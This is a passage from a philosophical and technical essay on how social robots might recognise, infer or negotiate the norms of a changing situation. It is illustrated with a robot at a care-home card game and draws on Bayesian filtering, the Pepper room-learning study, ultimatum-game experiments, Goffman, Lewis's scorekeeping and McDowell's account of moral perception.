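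The scheme's weakness is that uncertainty about the context can make an agent more confident in a wrong judgement about a norm. In their simulation of the library and the boardroom, one agent misjudged talking in the library because it was unsure of its context around the threshold. Yet it ended with a narrower interval than the agent that always knew its context (0.21 wide against 0.37), because it had counted the same observations towards both contexts and so had more data for each. It also narrowed its interval for drinking in the library to [0.29, 0.89], although the simulation contained no data on this and the other agent stayed at [0, 1]. Its evidence must have come from the boardroom.

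A robot at the card table could make the same mistake. If it doesn't notice that Arthur is hurt, it will treat the silence after the next joke as evidence of how these players behave in friendly card games, and conclude that they enjoy teasing less than they do.

Ayub and Wagner (2020), in *What am I allowed to do here?*, tried this representation on Pepper, a humanoid robot with a camera in its head. They drove it by hand to ten places on a university campus: two bathrooms, two classrooms, two libraries, two offices and two kitchens. At each place, Pepper turned its head to film the room, compared the images with what it had learned from earlier places, and announced its best match for the type of room. The experimenter then typed in the correct answer. Pepper correctly identified four of the five places whose type it had already encountered.

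Pepper then asked up to three yes-or-no questions about which of its six actions were allowed there. The actions were talking loudly, talking quietly, being quiet, listening, watching and walking. Ayub and Wagner set the limit at three because they expected people to find long questioning annoying. By the end of the tour, Pepper had learned that it could talk loudly in a kitchen but not in the other four kinds of room. The experimenter told Pepper that it could not talk quietly in the first library but could in the second, so it recorded [0, 0.5] for that action.

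The study shows that a robot can learn contexts and norms together while moving around a real building, and that the questions take only about ten seconds. It is weak evidence for anything beyond that. It covered only ten places, and the experimenter took the answers from earlier research on norms, so Pepper did not have to deal with people who disagreed or answered carelessly. A single "yes" also produced an interval of [1, 1], which leaves no doubt and so removes much of the caution the intervals were supposed to provide. The robot did not act on what it had learned, which Ayub and Wagner left to future work.

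Their contexts were also kinds of room, which stay the same while the robot films them. Pepper needed about 47 seconds in each place to take in the scene, make its guess and receive the answer. Joan's remark immediately changed what was acceptable, although the room looked the same.

### The card game as a filter

An agent tracking a changing context needs to update its estimate with each new cue. The standard tool is a Bayesian filter, which keeps a probability for each possible context. At each step, it adjusts these probabilities for the chance that the context has changed since the last observation, then revises them using the new cue. The following example applies the filter to the card game, using invented numbers.

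Suppose there are two contexts, play and distress. When the robot starts to watch, the chance of distress is 0.02. In each minute of play there is a chance of 0.02 that the game turns into distress, and for simplicity it never turns back. If p is the chance of distress at the end of one minute, then before the robot sees anything in the next minute the chance is

q = p + 0.02 × (1 − p)

The robot then observes a cue that is L times likelier under distress than under play. By Bayes' rule, the chance becomes

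p′ = Lq / (Lq + 1 − q)

Imagine that Arthur's reaction unfolds over three minutes. In the first minute, he puts down his cards, which players do for all sorts of reasons. In the second, he misses his turn and looks out of the window. In the third, another player makes a joke and nobody laughs.

| Minute | Cue | Times likelier under distress | Chance of distress before the cue | Chance after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
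| 1 | Arthur puts down his cards | 3 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| 2 | He misses his turn | 4 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| 3 | Nobody laughs at a joke | 10 | 0.38 | 0.86 |

None of the cues would be convincing alone. The missing laugh is the strongest, but if it had come in the first minute, before any other cue, it would have raised the chance of distress only to 0.29. Because the filter carries earlier evidence forward, three weak cues can together support a fairly safe conclusion.

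The estimate can also fall. If Arthur had picked up his cards in the second minute and laughed, which we suppose is five times more likely in play than in distress, the chance of distress would have dropped from 0.11 to 0.03. He might have put the cards down because his tea had arrived, and the robot could have gone on as before.

When should the robot stop joking? That depends on what each kind of mistake costs. If it stops while the players are still enjoying themselves, it raises a false alarm, and if it carries on while Arthur is hurt, it misses the change. Let F be the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a missed change. Stopping is better when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which is to say when

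p > F / (F + M)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, and the robot changes its conduct in the third minute. If a missed change is nine times as bad, the threshold is 0.1, and the robot stops joking in the first minute, as soon as Arthur puts down his cards. Two robots with the same evidence and beliefs can therefore both be rational and still behave differently. The robot with the lower threshold will often be wrong. When it stops at 0.11, the players are still only playing about eight times out of nine, and they will find it oddly solemn. Whether sparing Arthur another joke justifies those mistakes is a value judgement that more evidence about card players cannot settle.

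The arithmetic is simple, but its inputs are hard to get. To learn how much more likely a missed turn is under distress, the designers would need records of many games in which somebody was hurt, and those games are rare. The ratio will vary between people, because a missed turn is weak evidence of distress in a player who is always daydreaming. Multiplying the ratios also assumes that, within each context, one cue does not make another more likely. Arthur's missed turn breaks this assumption, since a man who has put his cards down for any reason is more likely to miss his turn. If the second cue adds nothing to the first, the chance after the third minute is 0.63 rather than 0.86. The robot that treats both errors as equally bad still stops in the same minute, but on weaker evidence.

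With a low threshold, the robot also needs regular signs that people are still enjoying the game. The game could become distressing at any time, so the estimated chance of distress rises slowly even if the robot observes nothing. If its camera and microphone failed at the start, the estimate would pass 0.1 after five minutes and the robot would fall silent, which is sensible when it can no longer tell whether anyone is laughing.

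### Whether people update in this way

Some of the best evidence comes from the ultimatum game, a bargaining experiment. One player, the proposer, offers to share a sum of money with another, the responder. If the responder accepts, both get their shares. Otherwise, both get nothing. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject low ones, apparently to punish unfairness.

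A single cue can change how people respond to an offer. *Fairness Norms and Theory of Mind in an Ultimatum Game*, a study of school-aged children, cites earlier findings that adults normally accept a low offer from a random device such as a coin toss or a roulette wheel, but that almost half reject offers of 20% or less from a person. The money is the same in both cases, so people seem to use the source of the offer to judge whether a norm of fairness applies at all.

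People also adjust what they regard as fair when the offers they receive change. Xiang, Lohrenz and Montague (2013), in *Computational Substrates of Norms and Their Violations during Social Exchange*, had 127 adults respond to 60 offers, each a share of $20. The participants believed that every offer came from a new partner, but the researchers had generated them all. One group first saw 30 low offers, averaging $4, and another saw 30 generous ones, averaging $12. Both groups then received 30 offers averaging $8. In this second half, the group that had first seen low offers rejected offers of $6 to $8 less often than the other group and reported feeling happier about those offers.

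Nobody had told the participants that the going rate had changed, so they must have picked it up from the offers. Xiang and colleagues modelled them as Bayesian observers, who begin by expecting $10 and treat that expectation as if it rested on four earlier offers. After 30 offers that average $4, such an observer expects

(4 × 10 + 30 × 4) / 34 = $4.71

and after 30 offers that average $12, she expects $11.76. An offer of $8 is then a pleasant surprise to one and an insult to the other. The size of this surprise in the model was a good predictor of how people said they felt about an offer, with a correlation of 0.62. Activity in brain areas that earlier research had linked to reward and risk also varied with it.

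The results support the general idea that people revise their expectations as evidence arrives during an encounter. They give weaker support to a filter like the one in the card game. The observer in this model assumes that all the offers come from a single source and does not allow for a change of situation. It averages the offers, so each new one counts for less than the one before. After the 30 medium offers, it would still expect $6.25 if it had started with low offers and $10 if it had started with generous ones. A filter that allowed for a switch could drop the old expectation once the new offers made a switch likely. Xiang and colleagues did not test their observer against other learning rules, so the experiment doesn't establish that people are Bayesian.

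Morasse, Beauchamp and colleagues (2022), in *How do children adapt their fairness norm?*, did compare rules. Thirty children aged 7 to 11 decided on shares of 20 tokens, first for 20 medium offers, then for 20 low ones, then for another 20 medium ones. After the low offers, their rejection rate for medium offers was 7.75 percentage points lower than at the start, although they did not report being any happier with them. A model in which the norm never changed fitted their choices less well than one in which they learned. The rule that fitted best was simpler than the Bayesian observer:

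new norm = old norm + ε × (offer − old norm)

The learning rate ε sets how far the child's expectation moves towards each new offer. With the study's average rate of 0.16, a child who expected 10 tokens and got 4 would next expect about 9. Because the rate stays the same, older offers have less and less influence, so this rule adjusts faster to a late change than the Bayesian observer, whose adjustments keep getting smaller.

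The comparison is slightly uneven. As Morasse and colleagues point out, the simpler rule lets each child have a different learning rate, while their Bayesian observers all learn in the same way, so the rule may have performed better because children differ. All the children also saw the offers in the same order, and some may have become more willing to accept medium offers through practice or fatigue. The adult experiment avoids this problem because it compared groups with different histories over the same stretch of the game.

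Both experiments also use the word "norm" for the offer a person expects. Under the definition used here, people must demand the behaviour of each other as well as expect it. Rejecting money to punish a stingy partner is some evidence of a demand, as Xiang and colleagues argue, but a person who rejects $7 after a run of $12 offers may be acting partly out of disappointment. The studies also concern one norm in a laboratory, where the only cue is a number on a screen, whereas Arthur's friends have to interpret a silence.

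### When no listed context fits

The filter divides all its probability between play and distress, even when neither describes the situation well. Bayes' rule uses only the ratio between the likelihoods, so a cue with a probability of 0.8 under distress and 0.2 under play moves the estimate as far as one with probabilities of 0.004 and 0.001, though the second cue is unlikely in both contexts. When Arthur's friends play a few hands in memory of his wife, they may cry and laugh within the same minute, and tell affectionate stories about her that would have been cruel a month earlier. The robot would swing between its two contexts or settle on one with great confidence, and be wrong either way. This is the most serious objection to the filter, because more evidence does not help when the filter can only choose among the contexts that someone has given it.

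One reply is to let the agent add contexts to its repertoire. Pepper could do this in a simple form. From its images of each room, it kept only a few averaged sets of numbers describing their visual features. When the features of a new place were too far from all of these averages, it said that it did not know what kind of place it was in and asked for a name. Five of the ten places on its tour were of a kind it had not seen before, and Ayub and Wagner report that it recognised four of them as new. In the card game, the robot could likewise infer a third context if everything it observes is improbable under both play and distress. An agent that uses pattern completion has no fixed repertoire, so it might describe the afternoon as a game in memory of a friend's wife.

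Both replies depend on the agent being able to detect the difference. Pepper judged rooms by how they looked, and the memorial game looks the same on camera as any other Thursday game. To recognise it as unusual, the robot would have to attend to what the players say about the dead woman and how they react to it, and it would have to know how they normally talk about her. Designers also have to decide how unusual a situation must be to count as a new context. If they set the threshold too low, the robot will treat every unusual afternoon as a new context and never gather enough evidence to learn the norms of any of them.

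A new context also comes without norms. In the notation of Sarathy and colleagues, every interval would start at [0, 1], and the robot could hardly try out a joke to see how people reacted. It could ask, as Pepper did, but Pepper's experimenter had the answers ready, and Arthur's friends may never have thought about whether jokes are welcome on such an afternoon. If the robot asks and Arthur says that she would have wanted them to laugh, the others may start joking because he said so. In that case, it is doubtful that the robot has discovered a norm that already existed.

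## The view that participants settle the context between them

Suppose Arthur says at the memorial game that his wife would have wanted people to joke, and his friends start joking because of it. He has helped to make the afternoon an occasion for joking, as well as describing it as one. People who think that participants settle the context between them regard this as common. In their view, the kind of occasion depends partly on how people treat it, so there may be no complete context for a robot to identify before the participants act, however good its sensors are.

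This view can account for the guest who mistook a wake for a party, even though it was a wake before he came in. The other guests had helped to make it one by wearing dark clothes and talking quietly about the dead man, and they might have let it turn into something closer to a party by midnight. The guest had to discover the context because he wasn't there when the others settled it.

### Defining a situation and changing its key

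The American sociologist W. I. Thomas used the phrase "definition of the situation" for the examination and deliberation that come before a person acts. In *The Child in America* (1928), he and Dorothy Swaine Thomas wrote: "If men define situations as real, they are real in their consequences." Their example was a prisoner who had killed several people with a habit of talking to themselves in the street, because he saw their lips move and believed they were insulting him.

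The man's belief had terrible consequences, but it didn't turn the strangers' mumbling into insults. Teasing at the card table is different, because whether it is allowed depends on what the players demand of each other. If all four enjoy a joke that strangers would find offensive, and nobody outside the game minds either, then nobody demands that it stop, so no norm forbids it under the definition used by Malle and colleagues. In this case, the way people treat the situation changes what they may do as well as what they do.

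The sociologist Erving Goffman described how people bring about such changes in *Frame Analysis* (1974). He assumed that people in any situation face the question of what is going on, and he used "frame" for the principles by which they organise events into an answer. One way to change the answer is "keying", in which people model an activity on one that already has a meaning but understand the new activity to be something quite different. For example, a couple at a wedding rehearsal can say their vows without marrying each other. Goffman took the idea from the anthropologist Gregory Bateson, who had watched otters at a zoo both fight and play at fighting.

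Joan's first remark to Arthur had the form of an insult, but her tone and years of similar remarks keyed it as teasing, and he accepted that key by laughing. After her second remark he put down his cards, and the remark she had offered as play became closer to a real insult. Goffman called this kind of change "downkeying", as when a mock fight becomes a real one. Joan could not key the remark alone, because keying depends on the participants seeing the activity in the same way.

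### Situated action and two notions of context

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman brought a related idea into computing with *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987). She filmed pairs of first-time users working with a photocopier that had a computerised help system. The designers had given the system a plan of what users would do at each step, but it could detect only actions that changed the machine's state, such as opening a cover or pressing a button. It could not register the users asking each other whether they had done something wrong. When users opened a cover for a reason the designers had not foreseen, the system treated this as the next step in its plan and gave instructions that made no sense to them.

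Suchman concluded that people use a plan as a resource while acting, and that the plan does not determine what they do. Canoeists may plan a route before they enter the rapids, but once in the water they have to respond to the current. She called such action "situated". The formal institution for a card game, with its dealer and order of play, is a plan in her sense. A robot that detects only the cards is in much the same position as the photocopier.

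Designers who wanted computers to respond to their surroundings often cited Suchman. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About Context*, Dourish argues that they nonetheless kept the assumptions she had criticised. They defined context as a set of facts that software could record alongside the user's activity, such as where the user is and who is nearby. He contrasts this with the view that people produce context by interacting.

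| | Context as a set of facts | Context as something people produce |
|---|---|---|
| What it is | information that software can encode | a relation, in which one thing matters to a particular activity |
| What belongs to it | designers can decide in advance | participants work it out as they go |
| How stable it is | the same features matter every time | it is particular to each occasion |
| How it relates to activity | it surrounds the activity | it arises from the activity |

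In Dourish's example, two people are talking about a book. Their location is in the background until one of them says it is too public and suggests moving, and then it becomes the topic. At the card table, Arthur's marriage was in the background all afternoon until Joan mentioned it. A designer could have recorded that he was married, but the robot would have hundreds of such facts about the four players, and almost any of them could become important if somebody brought it up.

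Dourish draws on ethnomethodology, the study of how people make their activities orderly and intelligible to one another. Harvey Sacks, who applied the approach to conversation, argued that people have to work at making things ordinary. When someone reports having seen an accident on the way to the bank, they present the accident as news and the trip as nothing special, and the listener goes along with both. If Joan picks up her cards after the second remark and asks whose turn it is, she is presenting what she said as ordinary. The others can accept this by playing on, or refuse.

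Dourish recommends that designers support the process by which people work out the context, instead of trying to capture the result. He suggests, among other things, that systems display their own state. He was working on ways to show people how secure their computer's connections were, because they want to know whether the system is secure enough for what they are about to do, and only they can decide that. By the same reasoning, the robot could show on its screen that it currently treats jokes as welcome, so that a player who disagreed could correct it before it told one.

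### A mechanism for changing the context

In *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, the philosopher David Lewis (1979) proposes a mechanism by which a single remark could change what is allowed. He compares conversation to baseball. At each stage, a baseball game has a score, which for Lewis includes the strikes, balls and outs as well as each team's runs. The score determines what counts as correct play, and the players' actions change it. A conversation also has a score in this sense, which includes what the speakers take for granted, what they permit, and how precise they expect each other to be.

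There is a major difference between the two. A batter may walk to first base after four balls. If he walks after three, he has broken the rules, and his walking doesn't create the fourth ball. But if someone says that all Fred's children are asleep, and nobody asks "What children?", everyone in the conversation now takes it for granted that Fred has children. The score has changed to make the remark acceptable. Lewis calls this accommodation, and his general rule is roughly as follows:

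> Suppose that what someone says at time t is acceptable only if component s of the score lies in range r, and that s lies outside r just before t. Then, if certain further conditions hold, s moves into r at t.

For things that speakers take for granted, the main further condition is that nobody objects. The rule also covers standards. If someone says that Italy is boot-shaped and nobody objects, the standard of precision falls, and it is then acceptable to say that France is hexagonal. Denying that Italy is boot-shaped, and pointing out the differences, raises the standard.

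The card table has rules of both kinds. If Joan plays a club when she should have followed suit with a heart, her play doesn't make clubs correct. The rules for teasing are more like those of conversation. At the start, the players may joke about Arthur's memory for cards, but nobody has tested whether they may joke about his marriage. Joan's second remark is acceptable as a joke only if they may. If everyone had laughed, his marriage would have become an acceptable subject. Suppose instead that another player, Ruth, says "That's not funny." Her objection is appropriate only if his marriage is not an acceptable subject.

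In one version of the afternoon, the others accept this. Joan says, "No, it isn't. Sorry, Arthur," and nobody disputes it, so the stricter standard now applies. If the robot then joked about Arthur's marriage, it would break a norm that everyone at the table recognises. *Scorekeeping* (2018), a short article that builds on Lewis's idea, treats an assertion as both a proposal to add something to what the speakers accept and a commitment by the person who makes it. Ruth has therefore committed herself too, and if she later makes the same joke, Joan can remind her of what she said.

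In the other version, Joan says, "Oh, he knows I don't mean it," and Arthur laughs and picks up his cards. They have rejected the standard that Ruth's objection needed, and they may now joke about the subject. The two versions could look and sound the same up to the end of Ruth's sentence. A robot that had recorded everything up to that point might estimate how likely each outcome was, but the players had not yet settled which it would be.

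This follows from the condition that nobody objects, since people can only object after someone has spoken. Ball (2018), in *Lewisian Scorekeeping and the Future*, concludes more generally that what a speaker says depends partly on how the conversation goes afterwards. If he is right, the robot is sometimes uncertain about the context because the players have not finished settling it, whereas a doctor who is uncertain about an illness lacks evidence about something that already exists.

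One could reply that the players' dispositions already exist, and that someone who knew Joan and Arthur very well might be almost certain that she would apologise and he would accept. For many purposes, a good prediction would serve the robot as well as an identification. But it would still be a prediction, and if Joan unexpectedly laughed and Arthur joined in, it would be odd for the robot to insist that the subject had really been off limits.

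Lewis noticed that standards rise more easily than they fall. After a strict remark, a looser one can seem slightly improper even if nobody objects to it, while a strict remark can seem commendable even when it gets in the way. He admits he doesn't know why. His examples are about precision and philosophical doubt, but the same is probably true of teasing. Even in the version where everyone laughs, Ruth's objection may make the next joke about Arthur's wife feel riskier, which gives the robot a reason to be slow to resume joking after someone has objected. It doesn't show that the stricter standard is correct. A resident who objected to every joke could make the game solemn even if every objection were mistaken, and Lewis warns against assuming that a change is an improvement because it is hard to reverse.

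Lewis's rule also leaves open how far a standard moves. In his example, one person controls what another may do. If the person in control says that some forbidden actions are now allowed, without saying which, then perhaps the ones that were closest to being allowed become permissible. The score would then have to include a ranking of forbidden actions as well as the boundary between forbidden and permissible ones. "That's not funny" is similarly unspecific. It could rule out jokes about Arthur's wife, jokes about illness, or all teasing for the rest of the day. Roberts points out in *Accommodation in a language game* that the conventional content of a typical utterance doesn't fully determine what the speaker means by it. The players would have to settle the rest with further remarks.

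A more serious difficulty is that silence is hard to interpret. Arthur may say nothing because he doesn't mind, because he is too hurt to speak, or because he depends on these people for company. If silence always counts as acceptance, the boldest speaker at the table will set its norms. The robot therefore still has to read faces and pauses, though it now reads them partly as responses to what somebody has just proposed. Lewis's example of control suggests that the speaker also needs authority, since in that example a statement about what is allowed changes the boundary only if the person in control makes it. A nurse who rules out jokes about illness has some authority of this kind. Whether a robot could ever have it is a separate question.

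### Extended norms

In the philosophy of robotics, *Extended Norms* (Arnold and Scheutz, 2022) states this view most directly. It starts from the extended-mind thesis, which Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed in 1998. They imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes what he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address there. They argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, and should therefore count as part of his mind.

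Arnold and Scheutz apply this idea to norms. They see a norm as a system that relies on external cues and on the agent's efforts to apply it in particular situations, as well as a rule stored inside the agent. The card players' norm about teasing might depend partly on Joan's memory of what upset Arthur last winter, partly on his expression when she goes too far, and partly on Ruth's habit of objecting. If Ruth moved away, the norm might work less well, even though nobody had forgotten it. One can accept this without believing that Ruth is literally part of anyone else's mind.

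Arnold and Scheutz contrast this proposal with two approaches in machine ethics, one in which a system learns people's preferences from their behaviour and another in which designers give it explicit norms. They think neither may be enough when people and robots work together, because the reasoning is spread across automated processes and human improvisation. People and robots have to share information, decide whom to trust and revise their plans together as they go.

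In their later paper on the spirit of a norm, Arnold and Scheutz (2023) raise more detailed objections. Behaviour alone may not show whether people are following a norm, as with Arthur's seat by the window. Observation also gives poor guidance in rare situations. A system that has never seen anyone push a pedestrian out of the way of a truck would have no incentive to do so.

Developers can also train a system on people's judgements about which of two actions is better. Arnold and Scheutz ask how many comparisons it would take to teach an instruction such as "show her some respect", and suggest that a thousand may not be enough. They add that the system learns little from a comparison between two equally bad actions. A language model may need relatively few comparisons, however, because it has already learned from many descriptions of respect and disrespect before anyone compares its answers.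 But even a model that understood respect perfectly could not have learned from its training what these four players would agree to joke about next Thursday.

Explicit rules have a different weakness. Arnold and Scheutz imagine a heated discussion in which the moderator asks a frequent interrupter to stop talking so someone else can finish. When the others later invite him to comment, he presses his lips together and shakes his head. He has obeyed the moderator's words, but people will think him churlish. Adding conditions to a rule doesn't always help. If a norm applies inside a shop but not in the street, defining the threshold to the inch may work worse than leaving it vague.

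*Extended Norms* proposes that designers still write norms down, but that robots combine these explicit norms with learning, so that people can ask for a robot's reasons and correct them. Its more radical claim is that people and robots may have to negotiate what counts as a normative context, as well as what a norm requires within it. The relevant principles may be incomplete, and may become accessible only through what the agents do.

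Suppose that, after Joan's second remark, the robot stops dealing and asks whether it should carry on. Arthur says, "Carry on, but leave my wife out of it." Nobody at the table had thought of this rule before, so the robot could not have found it in a list or in records of earlier games. Now the robot can store it and the other players can appeal to it. The robot's question helped to produce the norm. It also affected what kind of occasion this was, because Arthur could have got up and left, but by answering "Carry on" he chose to treat the afternoon as a card game that had briefly gone badly.

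The 2023 paper gives cases in which norms and contexts shape each other, but most of them involve little negotiation. When paramedics come to help someone in a library, nobody expects them to be silent. If they carry the patient out through an office and a bookshop, people in each place should stand aside, so for a few minutes the emergency turns three places into one context. An electrician making a critical repair in a utility room, though, should keep working. These cases show that the type of room doesn't determine the norms. But the library becomes the scene of an emergency because of the patient's condition, not because the readers agree that it has, and a reader who went on demanding silence would be wrong. Another example in the paper fits negotiation better. Shoppers normally pay before they leave a shop, but a clerk may set up a counter outside and ask them to pay there, and if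 they go along with it, the place for paying has moved.

The case for extended norms is philosophical. In *Soziale Roboter auf dem Weg in die Praxis*, their editorial for the issue in which the paper appeared, Schulze, Kauffeld and Tanner (2022) class the paper as one of two mainly conceptual contributions and note that it examines the idea through practical scenarios. Other researchers have made related proposals. *Making Place for Social Norms in the Design of Human-Robot Interaction* presents social norms as regulating interaction in real time, with each participant relying on changing information about attention, intention and emotion. Fantasia, Brinck and Balkenius (2022) argue that the field lacks "participatory sense-making", in which people come to understand a situation by interacting rather than by each interpreting it alone. They suggest using it as a pattern for designing interactions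 and a benchmark for judging them. Neither proposal is evidence that a robot can already negotiate a context.

### Whether the participants can be wrong

People often misjudge an occasion, so any plausible version of the view has to allow that participants can be wrong about a context they make themselves.

A single participant can be wrong about what the group has settled. Lewis considers defining the score of a baseball game as whatever the scoreboard registers, where the scoreboard might be in the umpire's head, or in many people's heads to the extent that they agree. He suggests that a conversation's score is whatever the participants' "mental scoreboards" register. He doesn't say exactly what these are, only that they change with the conversation roughly as the rules describe. On this account, Joan can be wrong about whether the others still accept jokes about Arthur's wife. If she and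 Ruth think they do and Arthur and the fourth player think they don't, there may be no settled answer. If a robot had to choose between "play" and "distress", neither would then be correct yet, so it would do better with "unsettled" as an option.

The whole group can also be wrong about facts on which the context depends. Goffman described "fabrications", in which some people deliberately give others a false idea of what is going on. If Joan has marked the pack, the other three believe the game is fair, but she is cheating them, and they can't make it fair by continuing to treat it as fair. The group can also be wrong without deception. All the players may take Arthur's forced laugh for amusement, and he would have good reason to say later that the afternoon was never as friendly as they thought.

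Finally, everyone at the table can agree on something and still break a norm. Suppose all four players, including Arthur, enjoy mocking a confused woman at the next table and agree that it is funny. The norm against it is the whole care home's, where enough people follow it and insist on it, and four players can't repeal it. Participants can settle only what they permit towards each other. Even there, Arthur's agreement means little if he goes along only because he is afraid of losing his friends.

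### How much is open to negotiation

Most people whose work supports this view hold something close to the claim that shared settings leave some matters open. That is much weaker than saying that everything about a context is negotiable.

In *The Unadjusted Girl* (1923), Thomas wrote that a child enters a group that has already defined the general types of situation and developed rules for them, and he described a rivalry between these definitions and the child's own. Goffman went further and criticised the way people used Thomas's idea. He thought that participants usually don't create the definition of their situation, but work out what the situation ought to be for them and act accordingly. This is close to the view that people infer contexts from cues. Keying also presupposes an existing activity to transform, since people could not play at fighting if there were no real fights. Suchman,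 too, left room for plans, as resources that people bring with them.

Lewis is also cautious, describing accommodation as a tendency with conditions and exceptions and allowing for other causes, such as something conspicuous happening in the room. Arnold and Scheutz write only that a context "might require negotiation", and they still want robots to have explicit norms.

Dourish comes closest to the stronger claim. He calls context an achievement of the participants and thinks it cannot be a stable description of the setting, separate from the activity. He considers this notion of context incompatible with the one engineers use. On his account, a rule is valid only to the extent that people enact it, and it becomes a shared reality because they choose to follow it.

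A community may settle its norms between its members without each gathering doing so. A banknote has value only because people generally accept it, but a customer cannot negotiate its value with a shopkeeper. Similarly, the norm against mocking the bereaved may exist only because people uphold it, but it still applies to four friends before they sit down to play. Dourish says that participants draw on everyday cultural understandings to recognise a context, so they must bring something with them. His example of the conversation about a book is good evidence that designers can't list in advance every feature that will matter, but it doesn't show that nothing is settled when people arrive.

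The weaker claim suits a robot whose manufacturer fixes some rules and lets the residents decide about teasing. But people may also disagree about which matters are theirs to decide. Joan might say that friends can joke about anything, and Ruth might reply that some subjects are never funny. If Arthur sides with Joan, they have widened what they may decide for themselves, at least for jokes about him. He could tell the robot to read out his medical notes for a laugh. But those notes also mention his wife's illness, and while she is alive the other players cannot agree to its disclosure on her behalf.

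## The view that judgement, not classification, shows what a situation requires

Some moral philosophers think that people must notice that something needs settling before they can settle it, and that this noticing isn't classification. Ruth had gone on sorting her cards after every earlier insult to Arthur, but this time, unprompted, she said "That's not funny." On this view, she saw that Arthur was hurt and that somebody should say something, and she may never have considered whether the afternoon still counted as friendly banter.

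What a situation requires in this sense goes beyond norms. Kindness may require putting a hand on Arthur's arm even though nobody in the care home would demand it. But the view matters for norms too, because someone who doesn't see that a remark could hurt has no reason to ask whether any norm covers it.

### What has to happen before a principle applies

Immanuel Kant held that people should act only on a maxim they could will as a universal law. A maxim is the principle a person acts on, and it includes a description of what she is doing. Joan could describe her second remark as livening up a slow game or as ridiculing a husband in front of his friends. The first description would probably pass Kant's test and the second probably wouldn't, but the test doesn't determine which one she should use.

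Vaccarino Bremner (2022), in *Practical judgment as reflective judgment*, traces this objection to Elizabeth Anscombe, who imagined a man pumping poisoned water to a group of Nazis. We can truthfully say that he is moving his arm, operating a pump, replenishing the water supply or poisoning the Nazis. Somebody has to pick out the morally relevant description before anyone can apply a principle to it.

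Barbara Herman, a Kantian philosopher, thinks that people do this with "rules of moral salience". Vaccarino Bremner explains that these rules direct a person's attention to the features of a situation that matter morally, but are not themselves moral rules. People acquire them through their upbringing. For example, a child is learning one when she teases someone and her father says, "Look at his face, he isn't enjoying this." He hasn't yet told her what to do, but she now knows where to look when she teases someone.

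Herman (1997), in *Moral Literacy*, describes the result as a learned capacity to acquire and use moral knowledge. She compares it to musical literacy, which a person lacks if she can date the great nineteenth-century operas but can't hear the difference between Mozart and Verdi. Similarly, a robot with a complete list of the care home's norms might recite the norm against humiliating people but fail to notice that Joan has just humiliated Arthur. Herman thinks nearly everyone can acquire moral literacy but can use it only in a local idiom. A new resident would know that jokes can hurt, but would still have to learn how these four players show that they are hurt.

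Upbringing doesn't always teach people to notice the right things. Herman points out that some of the values people grow up with come from unjust institutions. Someone whose family treated old age as a joke may see nothing wrong at the card table. Vaccarino Bremner responds that people can revise what they treat as salient. She uses Kant's idea of reflective judgement, in which a person forms a new concept for a case that her existing ones don't fit. A care worker who had always thought teasing harmless might watch Arthur and change her mind. But this can only happen if his reaction strikes her as odd, and a bad enough upbringing could prevent that.

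Onora O'Neill, another Kantian, objects that noticing is only a first step, since someone who has noticed bullying must still decide whether to intervene. Vaccarino Bremner replies that seeing something as "bullying" rather than "teasing" already suggests that intervening is right and laughing it off is wrong. Both seem partly right. Once Ruth sees that Arthur is hurt, she won't consider capping Joan's joke with a better one, but she may still wonder whether speaking up would embarrass him further.

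### A rule for applying the rule

Suppose the designers try to write down what Ruth noticed. They give the robot the rule "Stop teasing when the game turns hostile." The robot must then know when a game has turned hostile, so they add that this happens when a player withdraws because of a remark. Now the robot needs to know what counts as withdrawing. A definition might mention silence or looking away, but the designers would also have to define when those count, since players are often silent because they are thinking. If applying a rule always required another rule, nobody could apply any rule.

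This regress comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein's discussion of rule-following in *Philosophical Investigations*. In his best-known example, a teacher tells a pupil to keep adding 2. The pupil writes the correct numbers up to 1000 and then continues with 1004 and 1008. When the teacher objects, the pupil says that he went on in the same way. The teacher could tell him to do the same after 1000 as he did before it, but the pupil thinks he is already doing that. His answers up to 1000 fit both his understanding of the instruction and the teacher's.

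The example raises a doubt about what a rule can settle beforehand. Wright (2007) asks what kind of fact could make a rule already require something in a context nobody has yet entered or considered. On his reading of Wittgenstein, our understanding of a concept doesn't rigidly determine in advance what will count as applying it correctly. McDowell (1984) warns that accepting this would threaten the ordinary idea that things are a certain way whether or not anyone investigates them.

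McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, argues that we are right to expect someone who understands "add 2" to write 1002 after 1000, and that our confidence rests on people largely sharing a sense of what is similar to what. People tend to imagine a mechanism in her mind that produces the right answers, but this gives us no further reason to trust her, because our only evidence for the mechanism is the answers she has given so far. Stanley Cavell, whom McDowell quotes, includes in this shared background people's senses of humour and their sense of what counts as a rebuke.

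The regress wouldn't paralyse a robot, because at some point its software turns camera readings into an output without consulting a further definition. People must also apply some rules without consulting others. The problem for designers is that the robot, like the pupil, might agree with the nurses about every game in its tests and then disagree with them about the first game played in memory of somebody's wife.

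### What a kind person knows

McDowell describes a kind person as reliably sensitive to what situations require of her, and calls this sensitivity a sort of perceptual capacity. She need not have the concept of kindness, as long as she sees comforting someone, for example, as "the thing to do".

A kind person has to be sensitive to more than feelings. Arthur may be upset to learn that he has played out of turn, but the other players are entitled to have the hand replayed, and a kind person can tell when that entitlement matters more than sparing him. McDowell concludes that nobody can fully possess one virtue without possessing the others. A robot that detected distress perfectly but always gave way to whoever was most upset would therefore lack kindness in McDowell's sense.

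McDowell then argues that nobody can codify what such a person knows. However subtle the code, there will be cases in which applying it mechanically seems wrong, even to the person who wrote it. She need not have changed her mind, since no formula could have captured her view in the first place. McDowell takes this from Aristotle, who thought that generalisations about how to behave hold only for the most part.

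The rule-following argument supports this conclusion only indirectly. Adding 2 also depends on people's shared reactions, yet anyone can write down the rule, as McDowell accepts. The argument removes one reason for thinking that every consistent practice must have a code behind it, but it doesn't show that kindness has none. For that, McDowell relies on the repeated failure of attempts to write one. This is good evidence about the codes people have tried, but weaker evidence about all possible codes.

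If there is no code, something else must explain why a person acts on one concern and not another. McDowell's example is someone who misses a pleasant party to comfort a friend. She cares about her friends and presumably also likes parties, but the friend's trouble stands out as the fact to act on. In a fully virtuous person, he adds, such a fact can silence competing considerations instead of outweighing them. Ruth may have thought of a very funny reply to Joan, but if she is as kind as McDowell's ideal, the fact that it is funny gives her no reason to say it.

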